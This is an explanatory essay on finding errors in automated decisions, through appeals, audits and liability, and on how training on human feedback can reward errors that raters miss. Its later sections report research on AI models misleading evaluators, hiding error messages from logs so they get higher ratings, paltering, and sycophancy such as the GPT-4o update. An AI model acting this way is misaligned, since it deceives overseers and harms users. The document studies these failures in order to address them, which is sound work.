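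In 2024, Medicare Advantage plans denied 4.1 million prior authorization requests (7.7%) in full or in part, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and 80.7% of those appeals, or about 380,000, succeeded at least partly.

People are more likely to appeal if they have a strong case, or a doctor with the time to make it for them, so we can't assume that four out of five denials overall were wrong. The error rate among the 3.6 million denials that nobody appealed could be much lower or much higher. In the table, every reversed denial counts as a mistake and every upheld one as correct.

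| Assumption about the denials nobody appealed | Wrong denials | Share of all denials |
|---|---|---|
| None were wrong | 0.38 million | 9% |
| 5% were wrong | 0.56 million | 14% |
| As many were wrong as among the appeals | 3.3 million | 81% |
| All were wrong | 4.0 million | 98% |

The appeals figures are equally consistent with every row of the table. A reversal also doesn't necessarily mean the original denial was a mistake, because KFF notes that some original requests may have lacked documents the insurer needed.

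An audit can narrow the range. For *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) drew a random sample of denials that 15 large insurers issued in one week of June 2019. Coding experts reviewed every case file, and physicians examined the medical records in some of them. HHS OIG found that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. Mondaq's *HHS OIG Report on Prior Authorizations Under Medicare Advantage* puts the final sample at 247 denials, so the true figure could plausibly be between about 9% and 17%.

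This is far below the reversal rate, which counts only the denials that people appealed. In 2019 people appealed only 7.5% of denials, and a little over 80% of those appeals succeeded, so insurers reversed about 6% of all denials. If that week was typical, at least half of the denials that broke the rules were never reversed.

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025, the latest year with figures, large Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of standard requests and overturned 67% of the denials that people appealed. The apparent rise in denials from 7.7% may have little to do with the insurers' behaviour, because the new figures cover only the largest insurers and KFF weighted them by enrolment rather than by the number of requests. This weighting gives more influence to insurers such as UnitedHealth, which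 receives relatively few requests per member and denies a larger share of them.

Insurers don't have to publish how many appeals they received in 2025. A reported reversal rate of 0% could therefore mean that every appeal failed or that nobody appealed. Anyone judging a complaints process should ask for the number of decisions, denials, appeals and reversals rather than a single percentage.

An insurer can also have a low reversal rate because it is unwilling to admit mistakes. In the 2025 figures for plans sold through the federal insurance marketplace, Health Care Service Corporation overturned 16% of appealed denials and Centene overturned 54%. Health Care Service Corporation may make better decisions, or it may be less willing to admit a mistake. Medicare Advantage guards against the second possibility by automatically sending a case to an independent reviewer if the insurer upholds its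 own denial, so the patient doesn't have to know that the reviewer exists. KFF cites the inspector general's suggestion that this automatic review encourages insurers to consider appeals more carefully.

### When people complain and the system stays the same

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that people can notice a mistake, trace it to its source and still fail to stop it. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used automated calculations to claim that hundreds of thousands of people had received too much welfare. The system used simple arithmetic, with no machine learning. It divided a person's annual income from tax records evenly across the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported.

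Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. The system spread her annual income of A$26,000 evenly across the year, which gave A$1,000 a fortnight. It then treated this as undeclared income for the fortnights she was on benefits, even though she had correctly reported earning nothing.

She would know the debt was wrong, but the government expected her to disprove it, often with payslips from several years earlier. If a former employer had closed, she might have no way to get them. The government treated the system's estimate as evidence unless she could produce something better.

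Some people took their cases to a tribunal and won. In 2017 Terry Carney, one of its members, ruled in several cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal those rulings, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other people with the same kind of debt had little chance of learning about them. The department kept using averages for more than two years. The government did not concede that a debt calculated this way was unlawful until November 2019, in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato. In 2020 it agreed to repay about A$720 million.

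The successful appeals corrected individual debts but not the calculation behind them. A company can make the same mistake if its complaints team can refund customers but has no contact with the people who maintain the AI. For each valid complaint, someone should record what caused the error and search for other cases with the same cause. The company should also decide in advance when to stop the system. For example, it might suspend a type of decision after two valid complaints with the same cause, until an engineer finds out how many people the error affects.

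The company should also have to justify its decision when someone disputes it. If a flat owner questions a bill, the company can show her the quotation and the calculation, and suspend the payment until it has answered. A few people will dispute correct bills to delay paying, but the company has the records, and the owner may have no other way of getting them.

### Mistakes that never reach a database or a court

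Incident databases collect examples of AI systems causing harm, mostly from news reports and public submissions. They are a good source of ideas for the list of possible harms, but like news reports, they over-represent harms that are hard to overlook. A fatal self-driving car crash will almost certainly appear in one, while ten thousand slightly wrong rent assessments may not, because no tenant knows enough to report them. A rise in entries might also reflect more press coverage rather than more harm.

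Liability has a similar weakness. If a company must pay for the harm it causes, it has a reason to prevent mistakes that would cost more than prevention. But the incentive depends on the chance that a victim detects the harm and wins a claim:

expected payment per mistake = chance of a successful claim × damages

If a mistake costs its victim £5,000 and 3% of victims win compensation, the company pays an average of £150 per mistake. A check that costs £400 for every mistake it prevents would lose the company money, although it would save the victims far more than it cost.

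The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued in 1998 that courts could correct this by dividing the damages by the chance of being held liable. In the example, each successful claimant would receive about £167,000, which brings the company's average payment back to £5,000 per mistake. But a court would have to know the 3% figure, which nobody can work out from the claims alone. If nobody notices a type of mistake, even very large damages have no effect.

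Companies can also reduce what they pay in compensation without making most of their victims any safer. Suppose a system makes 1,000 mistakes, of which 100 are easy for the people they harm to notice and 900 go unnoticed. If 30% of the victims of noticeable mistakes win compensation and no one else does, the overall rate is the same 3%. A company that fixes the 100 noticeable mistakes will pay no more claims, but 900 people will still lose £5,000 each.

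Lawsuits sometimes uncover more than the original complaint, because a court can order a company to hand over its records. Liability is therefore more effective against a fault that a few victims notice than against one that no victim notices. Liability would also be more effective if the law required companies to keep records and audit them, because victims could then learn about harm they hadn't noticed.

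### Check cases that nobody complained about

A random audit doesn't depend on anyone noticing a mistake. The company picks cases at random from all the system's decisions, and someone who did not make the original decision checks each case against the underlying documents. The audit also covers people who never see the decision that harms them.

Suppose the energy supplier that uses AI to answer questions about bills audits 300 answers and finds no errors. This doesn't prove that there are none. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance that *n* randomly chosen answers are all correct is:

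(1 − *p*)ⁿ

To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample, set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 300 answers the result is 0.99%. If the true rate were any higher, fewer than one in 20 such samples would be free of errors, so the supplier can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of answers gives nearly the same result, an approximation called the *rule of three*.

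| Cases checked, with no errors found | Highest plausible error rate (95% confidence) | Errors this allows in 200,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 19,000 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 5,900 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 600 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 200 |

If each answer takes 20 minutes to check, the sample of 300 takes 100 hours. Whether a sample of that size is enough depends on how much harm an error could do. An error rate of up to 1% might be acceptable for questions about opening hours, but not for decisions to disconnect someone's heating.

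The calculation assumes that the auditors catch every error in the sample. If they catch only 60%, the highest plausible rate rises to about 1.7% (0.99% ÷ 0.6), and if they catch 40%, it rises to about 2.5%. The supplier can estimate the share they catch by planting errors among the audited answers. If the audit finds real errors, the supplier can also check which of them customers had already reported and use that overlap in the two-channel estimate.

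If three of the 300 answers are wrong, the best estimate of the error rate is 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2% to 2.9%. The three errors may be more useful than the estimate, because investigating each one can reveal a fault that affects many other customers.

### Choose the sample to suit the harm

A random sample of all decisions can contain very few of the ones that matter most. In 2024, a sample of 300 Medicare Advantage decisions would have included only about 23 denials. Even if all 23 had been correct, the error rate among denials could still have been as high as 12%. An insurer worried about wrong denials should therefore draw all 300 cases from denials, as the inspector general did with a slightly smaller sample.

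The delivery company could find its fault with an even smaller audit. If 5% of the 800 applications its filter rejected came from people with valid foreign licences, a random sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). The auditor would need to read the original applications, because the filter's summaries would list the licences as missing. Hiding the filter's decisions until she has made her own would help stop her from just looking for reasons to agree with them.

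Rarer faults are much easier to miss. If a fault affects one decision in 500, a random sample of 300 has a 55% chance of containing no examples. The company can improve its chances of finding the fault by checking extra cases from groups where it suspects a problem, such as applicants with foreign documents, but it should report those results separately because mixing them with the random sample would distort the overall error rate.

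Some errors don't appear in the file. An auditor can see that an applicant has a valid licence, but not whether she would have been a good driver. To find out, the company would have to hire some of the people the filter rejected. It could hire a few at random from those who meet the legal requirements and scored just below the cut-off, though that would reveal little about applicants with much lower scores. An insurer could not ethically run the reverse test by denying necessary treatment to see what happens.

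The audit should continue for as long as the system is in use. If the company replaces the model in June, an error-free sample from March is little evidence of how well the new one works. Regular audits may also make the ordinary checkers more careful. Axios mentions a March 2026 paper that found service workers failed to check AI-generated content mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors.

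The company also has to decide in advance what it will do for the people affected by the errors it finds. If an audit finds one rejected foreign licence, the company can search all its rejected applications for others, reconsider them and write to each applicant. Most will have assumed they were not good enough for the job, and would never have complained.

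## Use feedback in training without rewarding hidden errors

A company can use complaints and audits to find and repair individual errors. A developer can also train the model on those errors so that it makes fewer of the same kind. The model's learning then depends on which errors people noticed. Training may remove those errors while leaving unnoticed ones in place, or even making them more common.

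### The programmers who hid their errors

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth (2022) explains the danger with a story about a software company. An executive worried about errors pays programmers for changes that reduce the error messages on a manager's dashboard and docks their pay for changes that increase them. The programmers soon stop the software from reporting problems it detects. The dashboard shows fewer errors, but customers have as much trouble as before, and probably more over time, because nobody sees the faults that need fixing.

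Wentworth argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) creates the same incentive, because it rewards whatever looks good to a person. It fixes some problems and makes the rest harder to see. Engineers normally improve a design by trying it and fixing what goes wrong, which they can't do when the problems are hidden. Wentworth therefore calls RLHF "uniquely terrible" among ways of making AI safe, and thinks it makes a catastrophe without warning signs far more likely.

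People systematically overlook some kinds of mistake, and training a model on their approval selects for those mistakes even if the model is neither clever nor dishonest. Wentworth also considers the objection that ordinary organisations create such incentives all the time without destroying the world. He replies that organisations do hide problems, often until a disaster, and that humanity has survived this only because people are hard to wipe out with 20th-century capabilities.

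He connects this with a distinction made by Paul Christiano, who helped develop training on human feedback. Some goals are easy to measure over a short time, such as persuading someone or reducing the number of reported crimes. It is much harder to measure whether you have helped someone find out what is true, or prevented crime. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try several messages and see which ones work. But trial and error can't show whether Bob should vote for her, because there is no quick way to measure whether he chose well. Christiano expects people to correct misleading measures for a while, until the systems become too complex for them to do so. A police force under pressure to reduce complaints might eventually hide its failures and discourage people from complaining.

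A rater can say in seconds whether an answer looks correct, but establishing whether it is correct can take days.

### When the worse behaviour gets the better score

Training can favour hidden errors without any intent to deceive, as this invented example shows. An AI system drafts budgets from scanned quotations, some of which are hard to read. Behaviour A is to copy the digits it can make out. This gives a wrong price in 20 of every 100 budgets, but the price is usually absurd, such as £14 for a roof, so managers catch 90% of the errors. Behaviour B is to fill in a typical price for a similar building. This gives a wrong price in 40 of every 100 budgets, but managers catch only 20% of the errors.

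| Per 100 budgets | Behaviour A | Behaviour B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 20 | 40 |
| Errors caught | 18 | 8 |
| Errors missed | 2 | 32 |

If training subtracts a point for each error that a manager catches, A loses 18 points and B loses 8. The model will learn to use B, which makes twice as many errors and lets 16 times as many through. In general, if *e* is the error rate and *d* the detection rate:

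penalty = *e* × *d*

missed errors = *e* × (1 − *d*)

Halving the error rate reduces the penalty as much as halving the detection rate, so training favours whichever is easier for the model to learn. A would score better only if the managers caught more than 45% of B's errors (18 ÷ 40).

The same penalty can also reward accuracy. If the model could learn a behaviour C that gets only five budgets wrong, with half of the errors caught, it would lose 2.5 points and score better than with A or B. Training is therefore most likely to favour hidden errors when the model can't do the task properly, for example because the scan is unreadable, or when accuracy is much harder to learn than producing answers that look right.

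### Experiments with misled evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the idea on people, using small language models that are now old. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage in front of them. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. The students could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

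After training, the models were hardly more accurate, but people approved their answers more often. The table shows how often people accepted a wrong answer.

| Task | What training rewarded | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Predicted ratings of answers to such questions | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | Predicted preferences of ordinary chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
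| Programming | Passing the two easiest tests for each problem | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The students checked the trained model's programs at least as carefully, spending slightly longer on them and writing slightly more tests, but the errors had become harder to find. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test a student wrote. Afterwards, a wrong program could pass all of the student's tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed the student's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, yet its error was easier to see because the code was more readable. On the reading task, the trained model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence.

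Later work casts doubt on how far these figures apply to ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found that the experiment's code cut the passages to about a tenth of their length. In 86–88% of cases, the remaining text contained too little information to answer the question. The model that scored the answers never saw the passage, so it could reward an argument only for sounding plausible. When they reran the experiment, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

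They then gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and they no longer saw the scores rise while accuracy fell. They corrected only one of the three versions of the experiment and did not repeat the human evaluation. The programming task had a milder form of the same fault, which cut short roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

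Wen's team replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They said many training systems shorten texts, and that they had deliberately withheld the passage from one of the scoring models because real raters don't have time to check a long source.

The experiment is therefore better evidence of what can happen when whoever scores the answers can't check them, like a manager who rates a budget without seeing the quotations, than of ordinary training teaching models to mislead, for which it is weak evidence. The full passage let the model learn the equivalent of behaviour C in the budget example.

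### Raters who see only part of the work

Even a careful rater can reward the wrong thing if she sees only part of what an agent did. Lang, Foote and colleagues analysed this problem mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024). In their main example, an agent installs software and a rater reads the log. The agent can add a command that keeps error messages out of the log. If the log doesn't mention a program, the rater can't tell whether the agent skipped it or hid a failed installation.

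Suppose the installation works half the time. The rater gives 6 points for a success, 0 if the agent didn't try, and −4 for a failure with an error message. A hidden failure deserves −6, because the user doesn't know there is anything to fix. Let *p* be the rater's estimate of the chance that a log with no mention of the program means a hidden failure. The average scores are:

- showing errors: 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−4) = 1
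- hiding errors, if the rater knew everything: 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−6) = 0
- hiding errors, as the rater scores it: 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−6*p*) = 3 − 3*p*

The agent scores higher by hiding errors whenever *p* is below two-thirds, so even a rater who thinks half of these logs hide a failure will reward the agent for hiding one.

Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, because the agent gets a higher rating by making the rater overestimate its work. An agent can also waste effort on showing that it did well, such as by filling the log with details the user doesn't want, which they call *overjustification*. Lang and colleagues prove that if the behaviour with the best ratings is not truly the best, it must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same log.

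In principle, training can account for what the rater could see and what she probably assumed about the rest. Lang and colleagues tested this in four small simulations. Standard training never found the best behaviour, while a corrected version found it in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. They also knew exactly what their simulated rater believed, and no developer knows that about real people.

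Experiments with language models have since found a similar pattern. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after training on feedback. After training, the share of answers with the top rating rose by 48%, to more than 80%. In a shopping task, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and *paltering*, which means misleading someone with true statements. For example, a chatbot palters if it answers a customer's question about a television's resolution by praising the colours.

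### Flattery that users like

Some errors make users happier, such as *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them too much. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, that validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

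The checks before release had much the same weakness as the training. Automated tests looked good, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' reactions. It began to withdraw the update four days after the rollout started. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

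This episode supports Wentworth's argument more directly than Wen's experiment does, because it involved a real product and feedback from its users. Chandna and colleagues, who doubt that experiment, accept that training on users' reactions has misled people in practice. They distinguish this from training on the judgements of paid raters, who have less reason to enjoy being flattered. The April update's flattery was crude enough for people to notice within days. A slight tendency to flatter could have lasted much longer, and looking for users whose mood worsens would be a poor way to find it.

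*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) measured how common flattery is and how it affects people. Eleven AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The study also used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. When the community had decided that the poster was in the wrong, the models still sided with the poster 51% of the time.

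In one of three experiments, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering chatbot or a more critical one. Those who used the flattering chatbot rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more, were more willing to use it again and, according to the study's 2025 preprint, rated its answers about 9% higher.

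The person who never gets the apology is affected by the conversation but cannot rate it. The flattering chatbot in the preprint was also less likely to mention that person or consider their perspective, so the user had fewer reminders that someone else was involved. A developer who trained a model on these ratings would reward it for the harm. The experiments show only that this incentive exists, since nobody trained a model on the ratings. They also measured what people intended to do, not whether they later apologised.

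### Raters who don't notice a swapped choice

Training on preferences assumes that raters know what they prefer. Wu (2026) tested this in *Aligning to Illusions*. For each pair of chatbot answers, 50 people chose the better one and explained their choice on the next page. Four times per person, that page secretly swapped in the rejected answer as their choice. Participants did not notice 91% of these 200 swaps. One participant rejected an answer that described Lucifer as a planet, then praised it as specific and accurate when the page presented it as their choice.

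This doesn't mean that 91% of ratings are wrong. The participants couldn't see the two answers side by side on the second page, and some of their explanations still matched the answer they had really chosen. About 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps but let most of them pass, so they may have noticed some swaps without reporting them. Still, someone who doesn't notice that the whole answer has changed may easily have missed a subtle error in it.

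Wu then tested how unreliable choices affect the *reward model*, which predicts people's preferences during training. Wu randomly reversed some of the choices in existing preference data and trained reward models on the result. Reversing 16% of the choices halved the gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers in a small reward model, and reversing 33% halved it in a larger one. The usual quality measure, how often the reward model picks the answer that people preferred, fell by only 0.9 percentage points when a tenth of the choices were wrong, a drop few developers would notice.

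With half of the choices reversed, the data contained no information about what people preferred. Using the reward model to pick the best of up to 64 answers was no better than picking at random. Yet its scores kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen what looked like steady progress. Reversals did far more damage when the two answers in a pair were similar in quality, and a subtle error may be the only important difference between two such answers.

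AI judges have weaknesses too. Wu told 15 AI models that they had chosen the answer they had rejected, and nine almost always objected. But when Wu reported their choice correctly and pressed them to change it, the median model changed its answer 91% of the time.

### Does the argument go too far?

Training on feedback also removes real errors, as Wentworth accepts. Suppose a model gets 60 of every 100 budgets wrong before this training, and managers catch 54 of those errors. After training, it gets 10 wrong and managers catch 2. Missed errors rise from 6 to 8, but managers have 52 fewer errors to find and correct. The company is worse off only if a missed error does more than 26 times as much harm as a caught one (52 ÷ 2). Overlooking a missing £100,000 could be that harmful, but overlooking a misspelt street name almost certainly wouldn't be.

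A model may also be unable to distinguish the faults people missed from the features they liked. For example, a model might design websites for raters who all use laptops. The sites look wrong on very large screens, but the raters approve of them, so the model continues to design them that way. The model can't learn from these ratings that this is a fault, so they don't train it to hide the fault from anyone else. The first customer with a large screen will see it and can complain. If most hidden errors are like this, a developer can expose many of them by choosing raters with different equipment and expertise.

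This reply may weaken as models get better at predicting how people check their work. A model that could predict what a rater would test could learn to get only those parts right. Wen's trained programs passed tests that the students had not yet written. That looks like an example, but a simpler explanation is that training rewarded programs for passing easy tests and the students also wrote easy tests.

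Wentworth argues more broadly that either people can make AI safe by trial and error, in which case the outcome will probably be good anyway, or they can't, and training on feedback hides the danger. This may be a false choice, because trial and error can partly work. Training on feedback fixes some problems and hides others, so in a case of medium difficulty it could decide whether the outcome is good, especially if it reveals some failures early enough for researchers to develop better methods. Wentworth's defenders can answer that companies already fix whatever their customers notice, so further research on feedback would matter only in a narrow range of cases, though nobody has good evidence about how narrow that range is.

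*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) agrees that hidden problems are a serious obstacle but not that they make failure certain. It describes a scenario in which researchers gradually make a closely monitored AI *corrigible*, which roughly means that it accepts correction and helps people find its flaws. It roughly estimates a 75% chance of avoiding trouble from a sudden jump in ability, 50% of avoiding deception and 30% of avoiding confusion about the goal, for about an 11% chance of success overall. In his reply, Wentworth argued that people who measure a substitute usually misunderstand how it relates to what they care about, so the result may not even point them in the right direction. He made an exception for fields where enough customers can recognise problems. A company can test whether its own system meets that condition by planting errors and counting how many its customers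 or staff catch.

In 2026, plans to have AI systems do AI safety research raised the concern that fixing visible misbehaviour would leave a subtler kind of incompetence in place. A model might do this research badly because it prioritises appearing to succeed over succeeding, or because it isn't capable enough. People can notice the lack of effort even in easy tasks, so developers have a reason to train it away. But human readers and the model may both miss an honest mistake in a difficult argument.

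The same could happen at a law firm. Suppose its AI invents court cases, which the lawyers notice, and misjudges which contract clauses would protect a client, which they don't. If the developer stops it from inventing cases, the lawyers may trust it more, although it judges clauses no better than before. Training the AI to report its mistakes wouldn't help, because it doesn't detect the ones it makes about clauses.

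### Four remedies and their costs

Developers can reduce the reward for hidden errors in several ways, and each one misses some errors.

| Remedy | Main cost | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Collect ratings after the consequences are known | A long wait, or the work of simulating outcomes | Harm that takes years to appear or that the rater never sees |
| Have experts check a random sample | Expert time | Errors that look right to the experts too |
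| Reward answers that pass tests of correctness | Writing thorough tests | Tasks with no clear right answer, and anything the tests leave out |
| Measure hidden errors separately from training | A second sample that developers must not train on | Developers who choose too many versions by the same measure |

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used a shopping chatbot to test delaying ratings until the consequences were known. Customers couldn't see the products' features, so they had to ask the chatbot. With ordinary training, the rating came at the end of the conversation, and the chatbot learned to claim that televisions had features they lacked. Ratings rose during training while customers made worse purchases. With *hindsight feedback*, the rating came after a simulation showed whether the product met the customer's needs.

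AI models played the customers and raters during training. Liang and colleagues then tested the two trained chatbots on 200 people.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the chat (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction once the outcome was known (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

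A shop that asked for ratings only at the end of the chat would have seen almost no difference between the two, and might have chosen the misleading one. The method can work even if the simulation is sometimes inaccurate, as long as nothing the chatbot says affects the simulated outcome. The chatbot then can't raise its score by making the customer too optimistic.

The people in this study learned the outcome within minutes, but the flat's new owner would have had to wait a year to rate the £40,000 roof. Wentworth gives the example of leaded petrol, which immediately made engines run more smoothly but caused harm that became apparent only decades later. A simulation avoids the wait, but it includes only the consequences that its designers anticipated or its model predicts.

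How much hindsight helps also depends on who gives the rating. Participants who decided not to buy anything received no further information, so this method would not reveal that the chatbot had talked someone out of a good purchase. It also might not stop flattery, because the user may still be pleased a month later that she never apologised.

Suppose experts compare a random 10% of the draft budgets with the original quotations, getting clearer copies of unreadable scans. They catch 90% of behaviour A's errors and 80% of behaviour B's. If the developer trains only on these checks, A loses 18 points per 100 checked budgets and B loses 32, so the model learns A.

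Simply mixing the experts' checks with the managers' reactions doesn't achieve this. The managers still judge the other 90% of the budgets, and their reactions cost A 18 points per 100 budgets but B only 10.4. B still gets the better score unless each error an expert catches counts more than about 6.4 times as much as one a manager catches. Lang and colleagues likewise suggest combining a few expensive checks based on full information with many cheap ones, but the developer has to get the weights right.

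The experts need the source documents and enough time to use them. Wen and colleagues warn that developers, themselves included, can be misled when they look through a few outputs. AI judges can reduce the cost if they have the documents too. In *ContextRL* (2026), AI judges reviewed 30,000 wrong answers that had previously been accepted with high confidence, and they identified more of the errors when they had more reference information. Since Wu's AI judges gave in so easily to pressure, the developer should not tell a judge which answer the user preferred.

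**Tests of correctness.** When Wen and colleagues trained models on whether answers were correct, accuracy improved and the wrong answers misled people much less often. In programming, an answer had to pass every available test, an average of 34 per problem, instead of only the two easiest. The budget company could use ordinary software to compare each price with the quotation. If the quotations were readable, this would penalise B for all 40 of its errors.

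Thorough tests take time to write, and someone has to think of the unusual cases. The model can still learn to fail wherever there is no test, as in the program that wrongly merged back-to-back classes. No test can settle whether a chatbot gave good advice about a quarrel between friends. If the developer adds users' ratings to cover what tests can't, the balance between ratings and tests becomes important, as OpenAI discovered with GPT-4o.

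A developer needs a way to tell whether hidden errors are increasing, whatever signals it uses in training. Experts can audit a random sample of the system's work to find out, as long as the developer keeps the results out of training. If the budget system switched from A to B, the errors that managers catch would fall from 18 to 8 per 100 budgets. The experts, who catch 90% of A's errors and 80% of B's, would find 32 per 100 instead of 18. If complaints fall while audits find more errors, that is a strong sign that the system is getting better at appearing correct without becoming more accurate.

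The experts need to check more budgets to detect a smaller change. If they check about 150 from each version, the company has an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 18% to 32% in the share they find wrong. For the same chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2%, they need to check about 2,300 from each version. At 20 minutes per budget, that takes more than 1,500 hours for both versions.

The sample also becomes less useful if developers rely on it too often. If they compare 20 versions and keep the one with the best audit result, they are partly selecting for luck and for errors that the auditors miss. Drawing new cases each time helps, as does reserving one sample for the final release decision.

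If an audit finds a serious fault, the company should collect new examples of it for training, then draw a fresh sample to check whether the training worked. It should also decide before the audit which results would stop a release. In April 2025, OpenAI's expert testers warned the company about an update, but it released the update anyway because users liked it. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases over problems such as deception and unreliability, even when user ratings are good.
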